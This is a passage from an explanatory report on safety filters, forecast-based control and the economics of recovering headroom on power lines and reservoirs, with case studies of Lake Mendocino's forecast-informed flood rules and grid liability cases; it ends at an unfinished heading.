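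If the forecast is right, the flow is 93 megawatts rather than 95, a small loss. If the wind farms instead add 4 megawatts, the flow is 100 megawatts rather than 102.

The line needs 4 megawatts of headroom, however good the forecast is. The earlier controller needed 8 because its fallback corrected only half the error in one step, while the new fallback corrects all of it. The forecast is still useful for other decisions, such as which power station should make the change.

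### The check at one time step

Many systems need several steps to get back to safety, so the filter has to find a whole backup plan. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) does this for a single central controller. In *Distributed Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (2019), Muntwiler, Wabersich and colleagues extend the method to networks where each subsystem has its own controller and communicates only with its neighbours, as the regions of a grid might.

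At each step, the main controller of every subsystem proposes an action. The subsystems then jointly search for a backup plan that meets these conditions:

- The measured state lies inside the tube around the plan's starting point.
- The plan obeys the equations of the system and stays within the tightened limits for a set number of steps.
- The plan ends in a region where a simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

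Among the plans that qualify, they choose the one whose first actions are closest to the proposed ones. In symbols, they minimise

‖u₁ − ũ₁‖ + ‖u₂ − ũ₂‖ + ... + ‖uₘ − ũₘ‖, with ũᵢ = vᵢ + Kᵢ(x − z)

Here uᵢ is the action that subsystem i's main controller proposes, and ũᵢ is the action the subsystem will take. ũᵢ consists of a planned adjustment vᵢ and a correction for the difference between the real state x and the planned state z. If the total is zero, the subsystems take every proposed action unchanged. Otherwise, they take the closest alternatives that leave them a backup plan.

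Like the robust controllers described earlier, the subsystems can extend the rest of the plan by one step into a new valid plan, so a fallback always exists while the disturbances stay within their bound. That bound has to cover errors in the equations as well as outside inputs. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) applies the idea to more complicated equations. Its filter follows the previous backup plan whenever it can't find a new one. The filter's tube contains the real state only with a stated probability, so its guarantee is also probabilistic.

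The subsystems also share a fixed allowance for how far the real state may be from the plan. A subsystem that needs a larger share for its proposed action can take part of another's. Muntwiler and colleagues keep the total constant without a central coordinator, using rules that each subsystem can check with its neighbours. These rules can be stricter than necessary, and in their example of subsystems arranged in a ring, they prevent any share from changing.

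The simulation used nine masses connected by springs and dampers. Mass 2 was allowed to move a metre in one direction but only 10 centimetres in the other. Without the filter, its controller slowed it too late and it went past the limit. The filter kept it within the limit and left the actions for mass 8 unchanged. Across 20 starting positions, two efficient but unsafe controllers, each combined with the filter, performed better than a robust controller that handled the limits itself. The simpler of the two also needed 35 per cent less computing time than the robust controller. The disturbances always stayed within their assumed bound, so the test does not show how the filter would perform if that bound were wrong.

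A check that leaves out the worst case protects much less. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests each action of a learned controller by simulating a grid one step ahead. The paper's equations for the grid include disturbances such as line failures, but the check omits them. It also doesn't establish that a safe action will exist at the following step. On a small test grid, the learned controller kept the grid running for an average of 164 out of 200 steps without the check and 188 with it. With random actions that had passed the check, the grid ran for only 102 steps. If the check had guaranteed that a safe action always remained, every checked run would have lasted all 200.

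### Consistency and robustness

A safety filter keeps the system within its limits, but a bad forecast can still make it expensive to run. Researchers measure this with the *competitive ratio*, which is the controller's cost divided by the lowest cost possible with perfect knowledge of the future. A ratio of 1 means the controller matched that lowest cost, and higher ratios are worse. *Consistency* is the worst ratio when the forecast is exactly right, and *robustness* is the worst ratio for any forecast, however wrong.

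*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the trade-off with a skier who must decide whether to rent or buy skis. The same arithmetic applies to an operator that needs a spare generator for an unknown number of days and can hire one for £1,000 a day or buy one for £100,000. Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to hire for 99 days and buy on day 100, which never costs more than twice the minimum. An operator that relies entirely on a forecast buys on the first day if the forecast is for at least 100 days, and otherwise keeps hiring. It pays the minimum if the forecast is right, but if the forecast is too short, hiring costs can grow without limit.

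As a compromise, the operator can buy on day 50 if the forecast predicts at least 100 days, and on day 200 otherwise. The operator then pays at most 1.5 times the minimum if the forecast is right and 3 times if it is wrong. In general, buying on day 100q or day 100/q, depending on the forecast, with q between 0 and 1, gives a consistency of 1 + q and a robustness of 1 + 1/q. Apart from rounding, no deterministic rule can improve one figure without worsening the other.

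Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*, brought these measures to control engineering. They study systems of the form x' = Ax + Bu + w, in which the cost adds up squared deviations and squared control effort. Without a forecast, their controller applies u = −Kx. With a fully trusted forecast, it also subtracts a term g(ŵ) that prepares for all the predicted disturbances. They let the designer use only a fraction λ of that term:

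u = −Kx − λ·g(ŵ)

The resulting guarantees are

consistency ≤ 1 + a(1 − λ)² and robustness ≤ 1 + a + bλ²

where a depends on the system, and b on how large the predicted disturbances are compared with the lowest possible cost. Suppose a is 1 and b is 4. Ignoring the forecast (λ = 0) gives a guarantee of 2 in both cases. Half trust gives 1.25 if the forecast is right and 3 if it is wrong, and full trust gives 1 and 6. There is no ceiling on b, because a forecast can predict violent disturbances on a day when almost nothing happens.

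These formulas describe one family of controllers, and Li and colleagues also prove that another rule avoids the trade-off. It follows the forecast until the accumulated error passes a tiny threshold, then ignores the forecast permanently. This rule is perfect when the forecast is exact and, over a long run, almost as robust as the best controller without a forecast. But it would stop using any real weather forecast almost immediately. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) calls such methods brittle, because an arbitrarily small error can reduce their performance from the consistency guarantee to the robustness guarantee.

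The generator's buyer has no such option, because a purchase can't be undone once the forecast proves wrong. Buying energy ahead of time is also irreversible. *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (2026) proves that if a purchasing method costs at most 1 + ε times the minimum when its forecast is right, its worst-case cost is at least κ/(12(1 + ε)) times the minimum, where κ measures how widely the cost of energy can vary. Even without a forecast, no method can guarantee a cost below √κ/(2√3) times the minimum. When κ is 120, requiring the method to achieve the minimum cost under a correct forecast (ε = 0) raises the lower bound on this worst-case ratio from about 3.2 to 10.

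### Learning how far to trust a forecast

In linear quadratic control, where mistakes can be corrected later, a controller can also learn λ from experience. Li and colleagues choose the value that would have worked best so far. In a simplified version, which ignores how long each disturbance affects the system, this is

λ = (w₁ŵ₁ + w₂ŵ₂ + ...) / (ŵ₁² + ŵ₂² + ...)

If the forecasts were 4, 2 and 4 megawatts and the real changes were 2, 1 and 2, λ is 18/36, or one half, so the controller has learned to halve the forecasts. Li and colleagues prove that, when the disturbances and forecasts vary smoothly, this controller's competitive ratio levels off as the forecast error grows.

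A later paper, *Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025), removes the smoothness condition and covers systems with limits and more complicated equations. For linear quadratic control, the new guarantee is the best possible up to a constant factor. In one simulation, Li corrupted the forecasts during the middle third of the run. A standard controller that relied on them became unstable, while the learning controller reduced λ to nearly zero and had the lowest total cost.

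However, Li's guarantee that the system stays within its limits relies on the strong assumption that any action that is safe for one disturbance in the uncertainty set is safe for all of them. The power line does not satisfy this assumption. Aiming for 98 megawatts is safe if the wind farms change nothing, but not if they add 4 megawatts. The operator would have to tighten the limits first or add a safety filter, so learning when to trust the forecast does not remove the need for headroom.

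### Conformal prediction sets

A controller can make better use of a forecast that comes with an estimate of its likely error. *Conformal prediction*, a standard statistical method, makes this estimate from past errors, whatever model produced the forecasts. The engineer takes n past forecasts not used to fit the model and ranks their errors from smallest to largest. To cover a share 1 − α of future outcomes, they pick the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The prediction set extends that far on either side of each new forecast.

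With 99 past errors and a target of 95 per cent, this is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 1 megawatt and the forecast is a rise of 2 megawatts, the set runs from 1 to 3 megawatts. If the next error arises in the same way as the past ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th. A poor forecasting model still gets valid coverage, but its sets are wide.

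The coverage guarantee applies to the average over all conditions. Suppose one day in ten is stormy, and the sets cover 99 per cent of outcomes on calm days but only 59 per cent on stormy ones. Average coverage is 95 per cent, as guaranteed, but the sets fail most often when the grid is under most strain. If storms become three times as common, average coverage drops to 87 per cent even though the forecasting model hasn't changed. Some versions of the method widen the set after each miss and narrow it after each success. This can keep the long-run share of misses near the target as conditions change, but the set widens only after the controller has already faced an outcome outside it.

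Conformal sets are also a poor replacement for a worst-case bound because infrastructure needs coverage much higher than 95 per cent. With a forecast every five minutes, 95 per cent coverage allows about 14 misses a day. Reducing misses to one in a million would require 999,999 past forecast errors, or about nine and a half years of records, and the weather and the equipment would have to behave the same way throughout.

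Past data can also help decide when a fallback should take over. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) does this for a learned controller on a local power network. When the controller's estimated uncertainty reaches a threshold set from past critical situations, a conventional optimiser chooses the action instead. If the designer accepts missing 5 per cent of 200 such situations, the threshold leaves 10 of them with the learned controller. This fixes the share of misses among the past examples, but a new kind of emergency might not raise the estimated uncertainty at all. Schoellig and colleagues similarly note that one common type of learned model underestimates uncertainty if its assumed form is wrong.

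### Monitors and backup controllers

ARIA's gatekeeper design also includes a backup policy. In Dalrymple's original thesis, this policy takes over when the verifier cannot show that the high-performance policy is safe. The backup performs less well but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. Dalrymple also proposes checking incoming data against the world model while the system runs, especially the claims the safety proof depends on. For the power line, that would mean checking that each forecast was right to within 1 megawatt.

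ARIA has since dropped the machine-learning work that included training such backup policies. Ammann's revised thesis keeps run-time monitoring as an extra layer of defence and proposes certifying the main controller, monitor and backup together. Separate certificates would not be enough, because the main controller might leave the system in a state from which the backup can't recover.

Detecting a faulty forecast takes time, particularly when some errors are normal. Suppose a monitor checks whether changes in the flow fall inside a 95 per cent prediction set, and raises an alarm after five misses in 20 steps. If misses are independent, a sound forecast triggers a false alarm in about one in 390 stretches of 20 steps, or roughly once a month. If the forecast deteriorates until 30 per cent of outcomes fall outside the set, the monitor has about a three-in-four chance of raising the alarm within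 the next 20 steps (100 minutes).

The line needs enough headroom to absorb errors until the monitor raises an alarm. With the controller that corrects half of each error, a forecast with the wrong sign can leave a residual of 8 megawatts. Half of an existing 2-megawatt error may also remain, for a total of 9. Even if the alarm comes after one step, the operator can schedule only 91 megawatts, less than the 92 that would be safe without any forecast. If it takes 20 steps, the error can approach 16 megawatts and the safe schedule falls to about 84. A safety filter avoids this problem by checking each action in advance.

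Monitoring frees more capacity when a system leaves time to react. Suppose a storm could bring 30 million cubic metres of water into a reservoir, and the operator can safely release 5 million a day. Without a forecast, the operator must keep room for all 30 million. If forecasters always recognise such a storm at least three days ahead, the operator can fill half of that space and empty it again once the warning comes. The operators of Lake Mendocino in California similarly cap the extra water that a favourable forecast lets them keep. Safety then depends on getting three days' notice, which is a weaker assumption than an exact forecast of the rain but still relies on the forecasters.

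### When the fallback is not enough

A filter approves actions based on its outer bound, so it can approve an unsafe action if the bound is false. A filter that allowed for a loss of 1,000 megawatts would have approved Great Britain's schedule on 9 August 2019, shortly before the grid lost far more than that. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even small departures from the assumptions can make a filter fail. If a disturbance pushes the system outside the region where backup plans exist, the filter has nothing to approve. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore add a second planning problem to bring the system back to that region. This problem always has a solution because it penalises exceeding the system's limits but still allows it, so the limits may be broken during the recovery.

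*LEAP-CBF* (2026) replaces the usual bound on each disturbance with a budget for the total effect of all disturbances over time. In its quadratic version, an 8-megawatt disturbance uses as much of the budget as four 4-megawatt disturbances of the same length. The system can therefore withstand a brief shock larger than an ordinary bound would allow, but the guarantee ends once the budget is used up.

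Some actions also remove the fallback. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a safety mechanism works only while it receives the signal it needs and the action can still be reversed. An AI controller might shut down two gas plants overnight because strong wind is forecast. If the wind drops after an hour, a monitor can detect the mistake at once, but the plants may take six hours to restart.

A safety filter would have to account for the delay in restarting the gas plants. Suppose overnight demand is 1,000 megawatts, the wind farm could produce anything from 0 to 600, and the plants left running can supply 700. With no wind, the grid would be 300 megawatts short until the gas plants restarted, so the filter would block the shutdown even if strong wind were forecast. To approve it, the gatekeeper would need another 300 megawatts of reserve, or a guarantee that the wind farm would produce at least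 300 megawatts throughout the restart.

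## When is a richer model worth its cost, and to whom?

A richer model is worth having if the headroom it recovers is worth more each year than the combined cost of the model and the extra risk it brings. The operator and the public may reach different answers, because the operator rarely keeps the whole gain or bears the whole loss.

### A break-even test

For a single outside input, replacing a worst-case bound with a model pays if

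H > C + Δp · L

Here H is the yearly value of the recovered headroom, and C is the yearly cost of building, auditing and maintaining the model. Δp is the increase in the yearly probability of a serious failure, and L is the loss from such a failure.

Suppose the recovered headroom lets 100,000 megawatt-hours a year of power that costs £40 per megawatt-hour to produce replace power that costs £60. H is then £2 million. To estimate L, economists often use the *value of lost load*, which *Reliability as a Design Principle* (2026) defines as the cost of each unit of energy that customers do not receive. At £5,000 per megawatt-hour, cutting off 25,000 megawatts for a day would cost £3 billion.

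The following two cases use these values and a model costing £0.5 million a year. All the figures are invented. In both cases the operator pays for the model and bears a tenth of any loss. One operator is private and keeps the whole value of the headroom, while the other is regulated and must pass nine-tenths of it to customers.

| | Private operator, riskier model | Regulated operator, safer model |
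|---|---|---|
| Added probability of failure | 0.1% a year | 0.01% a year |
| Expected loss | £3m | £0.3m |
| Result for society | 2 − 0.5 − 3 = −£1.5m | 2 − 0.5 − 0.3 = +£1.2m |
| Result for the operator | 2 − 0.5 − 0.3 = +£1.2m | 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.03 = −£0.33m |

The private operator would press for a model that harms society, and the regulated operator would reject one that benefits it.

For society, the model breaks even if it adds 0.05 percentage points to the annual probability of failure, or one extra failure in 2,000 years. The private operator breaks even at 0.5 points, or one in 200 years, so it would want any model whose added risk lies between the two figures, even though society would lose from it. The regulated operator would turn down even a model with no added risk, because its £0.2 million share of the value does not cover the £0.5 million cost.

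### Who bears the loss

Courts have often left operators bearing little of the loss when infrastructure fails. The Texas freeze of February 2021 killed more than 240 people, and some estimates put the damage above $300 billion (The Texas Tribune, 2026). In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that the state's grid operator, ERCOT, had sovereign immunity, which shields it from lawsuits over the freeze. In March 2026 the court ended suits by tens of thousands of residents and small businesses against power generators, without giving reasons. Companies that own the wires are slightly more exposed, because the court found the claims against them inadequate but let the plaintiffs try again to show gross negligence (KERA News, 2025).

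The use of forecasts was the central issue in a court case about the Brisbane floods of January 2011. About 6,500 people and businesses alleged that engineers at Wivenhoe Dam should have released water before the heaviest forecast rain. The engineers later had to make large releases when the rivers downstream were already high. The trial judge found three defendants liable and assigned half of the damages to Seqwater, the public authority that owned the dam.

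In *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021), the New South Wales Court of Appeal reversed the finding against Seqwater. It agreed that the dam's manual required engineers to consider forecast rain as well as rain that had already fallen. But it rejected the trial judge's view that they had to predict the water level assuming they would release no water. It also applied a Queensland law under which a public authority is liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no such authority could properly consider it reasonable. The other two defendants, a state-owned water company and the State of Queensland, had already settled.

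An operator has more to lose than legal liability. Arent, Heath and Kaufman (2026), in *Unlocking Transmission Efficiency through Grid Enhancement Solutions*, observe that a blackout can also damage the careers of the people responsible, which makes them wary of new technology. An engineer who could lose their job over a failure, but would gain nothing from recovered headroom, has reason to reject even the safer model. Engineers can therefore be too cautious even in an organisation whose managers want to take too much risk.

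### Who keeps the gain

American utilities that own power lines resemble the regulated operator in the example. According to Arent and colleagues, these utilities earn a return of about 9 to 11 per cent a year on the capital they invest, but no comparable return on measures that make existing lines more efficient. Congestion costs the country $5 billion to $20 billion a year, and generators and consumers bear most of this, not the line owners.

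At a 10 per cent return, sensors costing $1 million would earn a utility $100,000 a year, while rebuilding the line for $50 million would earn $5 million. Part of this return covers what the utility pays to raise the money, but if the allowed return is higher than that cost, shareholders gain more from the rebuild even when the sensors would relieve the same congestion.

One remedy is to let the utility keep part of the savings. The SURGE Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in 2026, would set that part at 10 to 60 per cent for two to five years, according to PolicyRisk's *SURGE Act of 2026*. In the invented example, the safer model would pay for the regulated operator only if it kept at least 26.5 per cent of the value. At 60 per cent, it would gain £0.67 million a year from that model. But it would also gain £0.4 million from the riskier model, which costs society £1.5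 million, so too large a share can encourage the operator to take too much risk.

The operator's interest always matches society's if it takes the same share of the value, the model's cost and the loss. With a tenth of each, it would gain £0.12 million from the safer model and lose £0.15 million from the riskier one. Customers would pay the rest of the model's cost and receive the rest of the value. Larger shares would work equally well in theory, but an operator with assets of £300 million cannot pay more than a tenth of a £3 billion loss, whatever the law requires.

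Arent and colleagues also describe price caps, under which a regulator fixes a utility's prices for several years and the utility keeps whatever it saves. The utility then has a strong reason to cut costs, so the regulator has to make sure the utility also pays for added risk.

Legislators can instead require utilities to use the technology. *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right* (Lala, 2026) describes a US bill that calls for rules mandating advanced transmission technologies. *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (St. John, 2026) reports that even environmental groups that oppose the bill consider its transmission reforms vital to US climate goals. Under a mandate, the operator's own profit matters less, but the body that sets the limit still has to judge whether each use passes the test for society.

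### The least certain term

Engineers can estimate the cost of a model from quotations and the value of headroom from market prices, but the added probability of failure is much harder to estimate. An operator relying on experience alone would need about 6,000 years without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a model causes less than one failure in 2,000 years.

The result depends heavily on this probability. Suppose experts think that 0.01 and 0.1 per cent a year are equally likely. The expected loss depends on the ordinary average of the two, 0.055 per cent, at which society loses £0.15 million. An engineer who compromised on 0.03 per cent, roughly three times one figure and a third of the other, would wrongly conclude that society gains £0.6 million. The higher estimate accounts for most of the average, so ruling it out is worth more than refining the lower one.

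A richer model can also reduce the probability of failure, because the old bound may have been false. Some power lines have fixed ratings above what they can safely carry in still air. Suppose such a rating carries a 0.05 per cent chance of serious failure each year, and a model that uses wind measurements cuts this to 0.03 per cent. The expected loss would fall by £0.6 million a year, which would justify the £0.5 million model even if it recovered no headroom. An operator who assumes the old bound never fails would miss this benefit.

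The size of the loss is uncertain too. Ovaere and Proost (2016), in *Electricity transmission reliability*, point out that planners usually assume a single value of lost load for a whole region, although the true value depends on who loses power, when and for how long. If the loss were £30 billion instead of £3 billion, society would break even at one extra failure in 20,000 years. *Transmission Expansion with Large, Discrete Data Center Realization Uncertainty* (2026) finds a similar effect when planners do not know which data centres companies will build. On a 21-node test grid, a plan based on probabilities came closer to a conservative plan as the value of lost load rose, in both spending on lines and unmet demand. When failures are very expensive, a model may therefore recover little headroom that planners would want to use.

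### Recovering only part of the headroom

An operator can use only part of the headroom that a model recovers. Suppose that using half of it in the riskier case is worth £1.4 million and adds 0.02 percentage points to the yearly probability of failure. Society then gains £0.3 million, instead of losing £1.5 million when the operator uses all of it. The best stopping point is where the value of one more megawatt equals the expected loss it adds.

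Ovaere and Proost calculate this point for four identical power lines between two regions. Grid operators usually follow the *N-1 rule*, which requires the grid to withstand the failure of any single component without cutting off customers. Under this rule, the four lines may carry at most three-quarters of their combined capacity. The rule ignores how likely a failure is and what it would cost.

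In their example, each of the four lines has a 0.02 per cent chance of being out of service, and lost load costs €5,000 per megawatt-hour. Once the flow exceeds three-quarters of capacity, losing any one line forces the operator to cut off some customers. Each further megawatt-hour therefore adds about 4 × 0.0002 × €5,000 = €4 to the expected cost. It also adds a second cost, because the chance that the overload spreads into a wider blackout grows with the flow. At 81 per cent of capacity, the two costs of one more megawatt-hour together reach about €6.45, which equals its saving in generation costs, so the operator should stop there.

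The net benefit of the connection is 3 per cent higher at this point than under the N-1 rule. Ovaere and Proost cite other studies of small test grids that found gains of 0.3 to 7.1 per cent, with the largest in bad weather. If line failures are likely enough, the best flow is below three-quarters of capacity, so the fixed rule is not cautious enough.

They assume that the operator acts in the public interest. With the same figures, an operator that kept all the savings but bore only a tenth of the cost of interruptions would do best to fill the lines completely.

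### Cheaper ways to recover headroom

A model that passes the test may still be a worse choice than faster control, storage or better measurement. On the 100-megawatt power line, for example, a controller that corrects each error fully needs 4 megawatts of headroom instead of 8.

A 4-megawatt battery could have the same effect by absorbing the part of the error above 4 megawatts. If the wind farms rose from zero to 20 megawatts as fast as they could, the battery would need to store only about 1 megawatt-hour. The operator would have to keep that much capacity free but would not need to trust a model of the wind.

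Suppose the battery costs £1.2 million a year and recovers the same £2 million of value as the model. Society gains £0.8 million, more than with the riskier model but less than with the safer one. Buying both makes little sense, because the operator can use the same headroom only once.

Upgrading a transmission line can be a cheaper physical remedy than adding storage. In the case study in *Assessing the Reliability Benefits of Energy Storage as a Transmission Asset* (2024), the least-cost plan was to upgrade a heavily congested line between a region with surplus renewable power and one with high demand. The upgrade also made the supply more reliable.

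Operators can also redirect power to lines with spare capacity. *Utility Perspectives on Making Grid-Enhancing Technologies Work* (Okullo, Caspary and colleagues, 2025) reports that National Grid in Britain installed devices at three substations to steer power between lines. These made room for another 1.5 gigawatts of renewable power and saved $500 million over seven years. In the central United States, MISO saved an estimated $24 million in congestion costs in 2024 by switching lines in and out of service to reroute power. Both methods need an accurate model of the grid, but not a richer model of the weather. The figures come from the operators, and Arent and colleagues caution that independent evaluations of such technologies are scarce.

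Measurement is often the best place to start, because it can recover headroom, as Tacoma Power's laser surveys did, and also show whether the old bound was true. If a survey found a line hanging too low, the operator would know to reduce the line's rating, even if it never bought a model.

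## Does lost efficiency lead operators to press for richer models?

Operators press for richer models when they themselves lose out from unused capacity. At Lake Mendocino in California, a water agency that had lost water under a cautious flood rule helped lead the work to add forecasts to the rule. By contrast, most owners of American power lines, who keep little of the value of extra capacity, asked for exceptions when a regulator required more accurate line ratings. Failures also create demand for better models, which may leave operators with less usable capacity than before.

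### An empty flood pool in a drought

Lake Mendocino lies on a branch of the Russian River, north of San Francisco. It can hold 116,500 acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres) before water runs over the spillway. Sonoma Water, the local water agency, controls releases while the lake is within its water-supply pool. When the lake rises above that level into its flood pool, the US Army Corps of Engineers, which owns the dam, takes over. Sonoma Water is therefore the operator that gains from a fuller lake, but the Corps limits how full the lake can be kept.

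Lake Mendocino's storage limit depended only on the date. From November to the end of February the lake could hold 68,400 acre-feet, and the US Army Corps of Engineers released anything above that as quickly as it safely could. The limit then rose to 111,000 acre-feet by 10 May. *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues, 2020) notes that the rule used no forecasts. It was designed for a large storm arriving without warning on any winter day, so 48,100 acre-feet, or 41 per cent of the lake, had to stay empty all winter. A Corps official quoted in Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025) said that the Corps had to make room for the next storm "regardless of the upcoming weather".

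The rule led to the loss of water that was needed later. After a storm in December 2012, the Corps released the stormwater as its manual required, and the lake fell by more than 35 per cent, according to NOAA's *Improving Reliability for Droughts and Floods* (2016), a handout from the US weather and oceans agency. The following year was the driest on record. By December 2013 the lake was extremely low, and it stayed low through 2014.

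Along with the flood rule, a drop in water transfers contributed to the shortage. Lake Mendocino gets some of its water from the Eel River, through a tunnel and a hydroelectric plant. Jasperse and colleagues report that changes at the plant after 2006 cut these transfers by 56 per cent. The flood rule had hardly changed since 1959, but each acre-foot released to the sea under it was now harder to replace, which raised the value of the recovered headroom in the break-even test.

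### Four ways to use a forecast

In 2014, a committee began working to bring forecasts into the flood rule. Its chairs were Jay Jasperse, Sonoma Water's chief engineer, and Martin Ralph, who directs a weather research centre at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. Its members included the Corps and the National Weather Service. Ralph's centre develops storm forecasts, so it also had an interest in their wider use.

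The committee first had to establish how far ahead forecasters must recognise a dangerous storm. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (Talbot and Yeates, 2026), a presentation by two Corps researchers, puts this at three to five days. The Corps needs two days to release the extra water, which then takes one to three days to pass Guerneville, a town downstream that often floods. Forecasters can often give that much notice because almost all the region's large storms are atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that develop over the Pacific.

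Jasperse and colleagues compared the old rule with four alternatives, using river flows and reconstructed forecasts from 1985 to 2017. Sonoma Water developed the most ambitious alternative, Ensemble Forecast Operations, which removes the seasonal limit and uses an ensemble, a set of forecasts of river flow over the next 15 days. A computer simulates the lake's storage under each forecast as if the dam released nothing, and counts how many forecasts would take the lake above 111,000 acre-feet. If the share exceeds a permitted level, which varies with the number of days ahead, the computer calculates the release that would bring it back down to that level. With 40 forecasts and a permitted share of 10 per cent, for example, four may exceed the threshold. If seven do, the dam has to release enough water to bring three of them below it.

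The Hybrid plan makes the same calculation but caps the lake's midwinter storage at 80,050 acre-feet, so operators can fill only 11,650 acre-feet of the flood pool, however wrong the forecast is. The Modified Hybrid plan keeps this cap but lets them start refilling the lake on 15 February instead of 1 March.

Corps engineers designed a simpler plan around a single forecast of inflow to the lake over the next five days. If the forecast is below 15,000 acre-feet, the lake may hold 11,000 acre-feet more than the old limit. Above 15,000, the old limit applies, and above 20,000, the limit drops to 10,000 acre-feet below the old one. The limit rises again only after the forecast falls 3,000 acre-feet below a threshold, which keeps the limit from switching back and forth. This plan also starts the refill in mid-February.

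| Plan | Forecast | Most extra water in midwinter (acre-feet) | Increase in median storage on 10 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 15-day ensemble | 42,600 | 27% |
| Modified Hybrid | 15-day ensemble | 11,650 | 20% |
| Five-day | Single five-day forecast | 11,000 | 18% |
| Hybrid | 15-day ensemble | 11,650 | 15% |

The Corps' simple plan achieved two-thirds of the largest gain. It allows about as much extra water as the Modified Hybrid and starts refilling at about the same time, so the 2-percentage-point difference between them suggests that the richer forecast added little. Changing the refill date in the Hybrid plan added 5 points.

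More stored water also brought diminishing returns. The full ensemble plan gained about a third more water than the Modified Hybrid, but the committee estimated that it would be worth only 5 per cent more, at $9.9 million a year compared with $9.4 million. It also cut hydropower at the dam by 13 per cent, whereas the other three plans raised it by about 4 per cent.

### Did the forecasts make floods worse?

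In the simulations, total expected flood damage along the river was $15.2 million a year under the old rule and between 0.2 and 2 per cent less under the four new plans. In the area around Cloverdale, expected damage rose under all four plans, by at most 2.3 per cent.

Storing more water did not increase total damage, because each plan also allows the Corps to draw the lake down below the old limit when an extreme storm is forecast. In a flood with a 1-in-50 chance of happening in any year, the uncontrolled flow over the spillway was 68 per cent smaller under the ensemble and five-day plans, and 83 per cent smaller under the two hybrids. In a 1-in-500 flood, the reductions ranged from 28 to 56 per cent and were smallest under the ensemble plan, which stored the most water.

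For the rarest floods, the forecasters scaled up four real storms along with their forecasts, so the results show how the plans perform when forecasters predict an extreme storm about as well as they predicted those four. If they failed to predict a storm, the lake could be fuller when it hit than the old rule would have allowed, and the Corps would have to answer for that added risk.

### Two winters of trials

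Since 2016, Corps regulations had let engineers consider forecasts when planning, but releases were to follow observed conditions "to the extent practicable", as Talbot and Yeates note. To test the new approach, the committee needed permission to depart from the lake's manual. In California, the Corps treats a departure of up to 5 per cent of a reservoir's total storage as minor, and normally limits it to ten days. A larger departure requires an assessment of the risks and environmental effects.

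The committee applied for a major departure in November 2017 and received approval a year later. The trial used the Hybrid plan, and the Corps kept the final decision whenever the lake was above the old limit. The first winter was wet, and the lake ended it with no more water than the old rule would have left. In February 2019, forecasters did not predict that an atmospheric river would stall over the valley, and the Russian River flooded. According to Jasperse and colleagues, the dam's operators still managed the lake safely.

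That forecast affected what the Corps would accept next. The committee had found that an earlier refill was the most effective way to store more water, but the Corps' San Francisco district was reluctant to allow it after the flood. The committee settled for the same terms with one addition, and *Water Year (WY) 2020 Deviation Request Lake Mendocino* (Jasperse and Ralph, 2019) requested a second trial on that basis. The Corps could now draw the lake down into the water supply before a large storm, provided that Sonoma Water agreed. Both agencies could therefore refuse added risk, whether of flooding for the Corps or of lost water for Sonoma Water.

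The second winter was the third driest in 127 years. By its end, the lake held over 11,000 acre-feet (19 per cent) more water than it would have under the old rule. About 5,000 acre-feet of the extra water arrived through the Eel River tunnel in February, when no rain fell, and operators following the old rule would have released it to the sea. Sonoma Water's *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations* says the extra water probably kept the lake from running dry in October 2021.

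Jasperse and colleagues also report that the dam's operators would regard any flow over the spillway as a failure, even though its designers expected such flow in floods rarer than 1 in 50 years. This attitude helps explain the Corps' caution. The operators would be blamed for a spill, while Sonoma Water's customers would benefit from a fuller lake.

### What the Corps finally allowed

The committee recommended the Modified Hybrid, which uses a 15-day ensemble, but the manual that the Corps approved on 8 October 2025 is closer to the Corps engineers' own plan. The draft manual let the Corps store up to 11,650 acre-feet in the flood pool based on single five-day forecasts, according to the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025), which announced the draft for public comment. The final terms appear to be the same. Scripps Institution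 of Oceanography gives the same cap and says the Corps has discretion over its use, and a congratulatory letter from the Western States Water Council (2025) describes the new manual as based on five-day forecasts.

The cap equals the one the Corps had tested in the trials. It frees about a quarter of the winter flood pool for storage, and the other three-quarters must still be kept empty whatever the forecast. The operator's richer model, the ensemble method, is used only for advice. In winter and spring, Sonoma Water runs it at least once a day and sends the Corps the results and recommended releases. The Corps sets the limit and decides how much to rely on the model.

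Sonoma Water reports that the lake stored 20 per cent more water in the first year under the new manual. Talbot and Yeates value the water gained at three Californian reservoirs since 2020 at $124.8 million, compared with $93.4 million spent on research up to 2026. They assume that a household's annual supply is worth about $500 and subtract nothing for added flood risk. But the $93.4 million also covered research on reservoirs that have yet to gain any water.

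By then the Corps itself had begun to promote forecasts. A law passed in 2024 requires it to include them in every updated reservoir manual "to the maximum extent practicable". In September 2025, one of its generals told a congressional hearing that the Corps wanted to use the method throughout the country. Twenty dams in California, Oregon and Washington are now part of the programme. It may spread more slowly in the central and southeastern states, where Talbot and Yeates show that forecasts of heavy rain are less accurate. Operators there may want the water just as much, but forecasts are not yet good enough to justify keeping their reservoirs fuller.

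### Who asked for better line ratings

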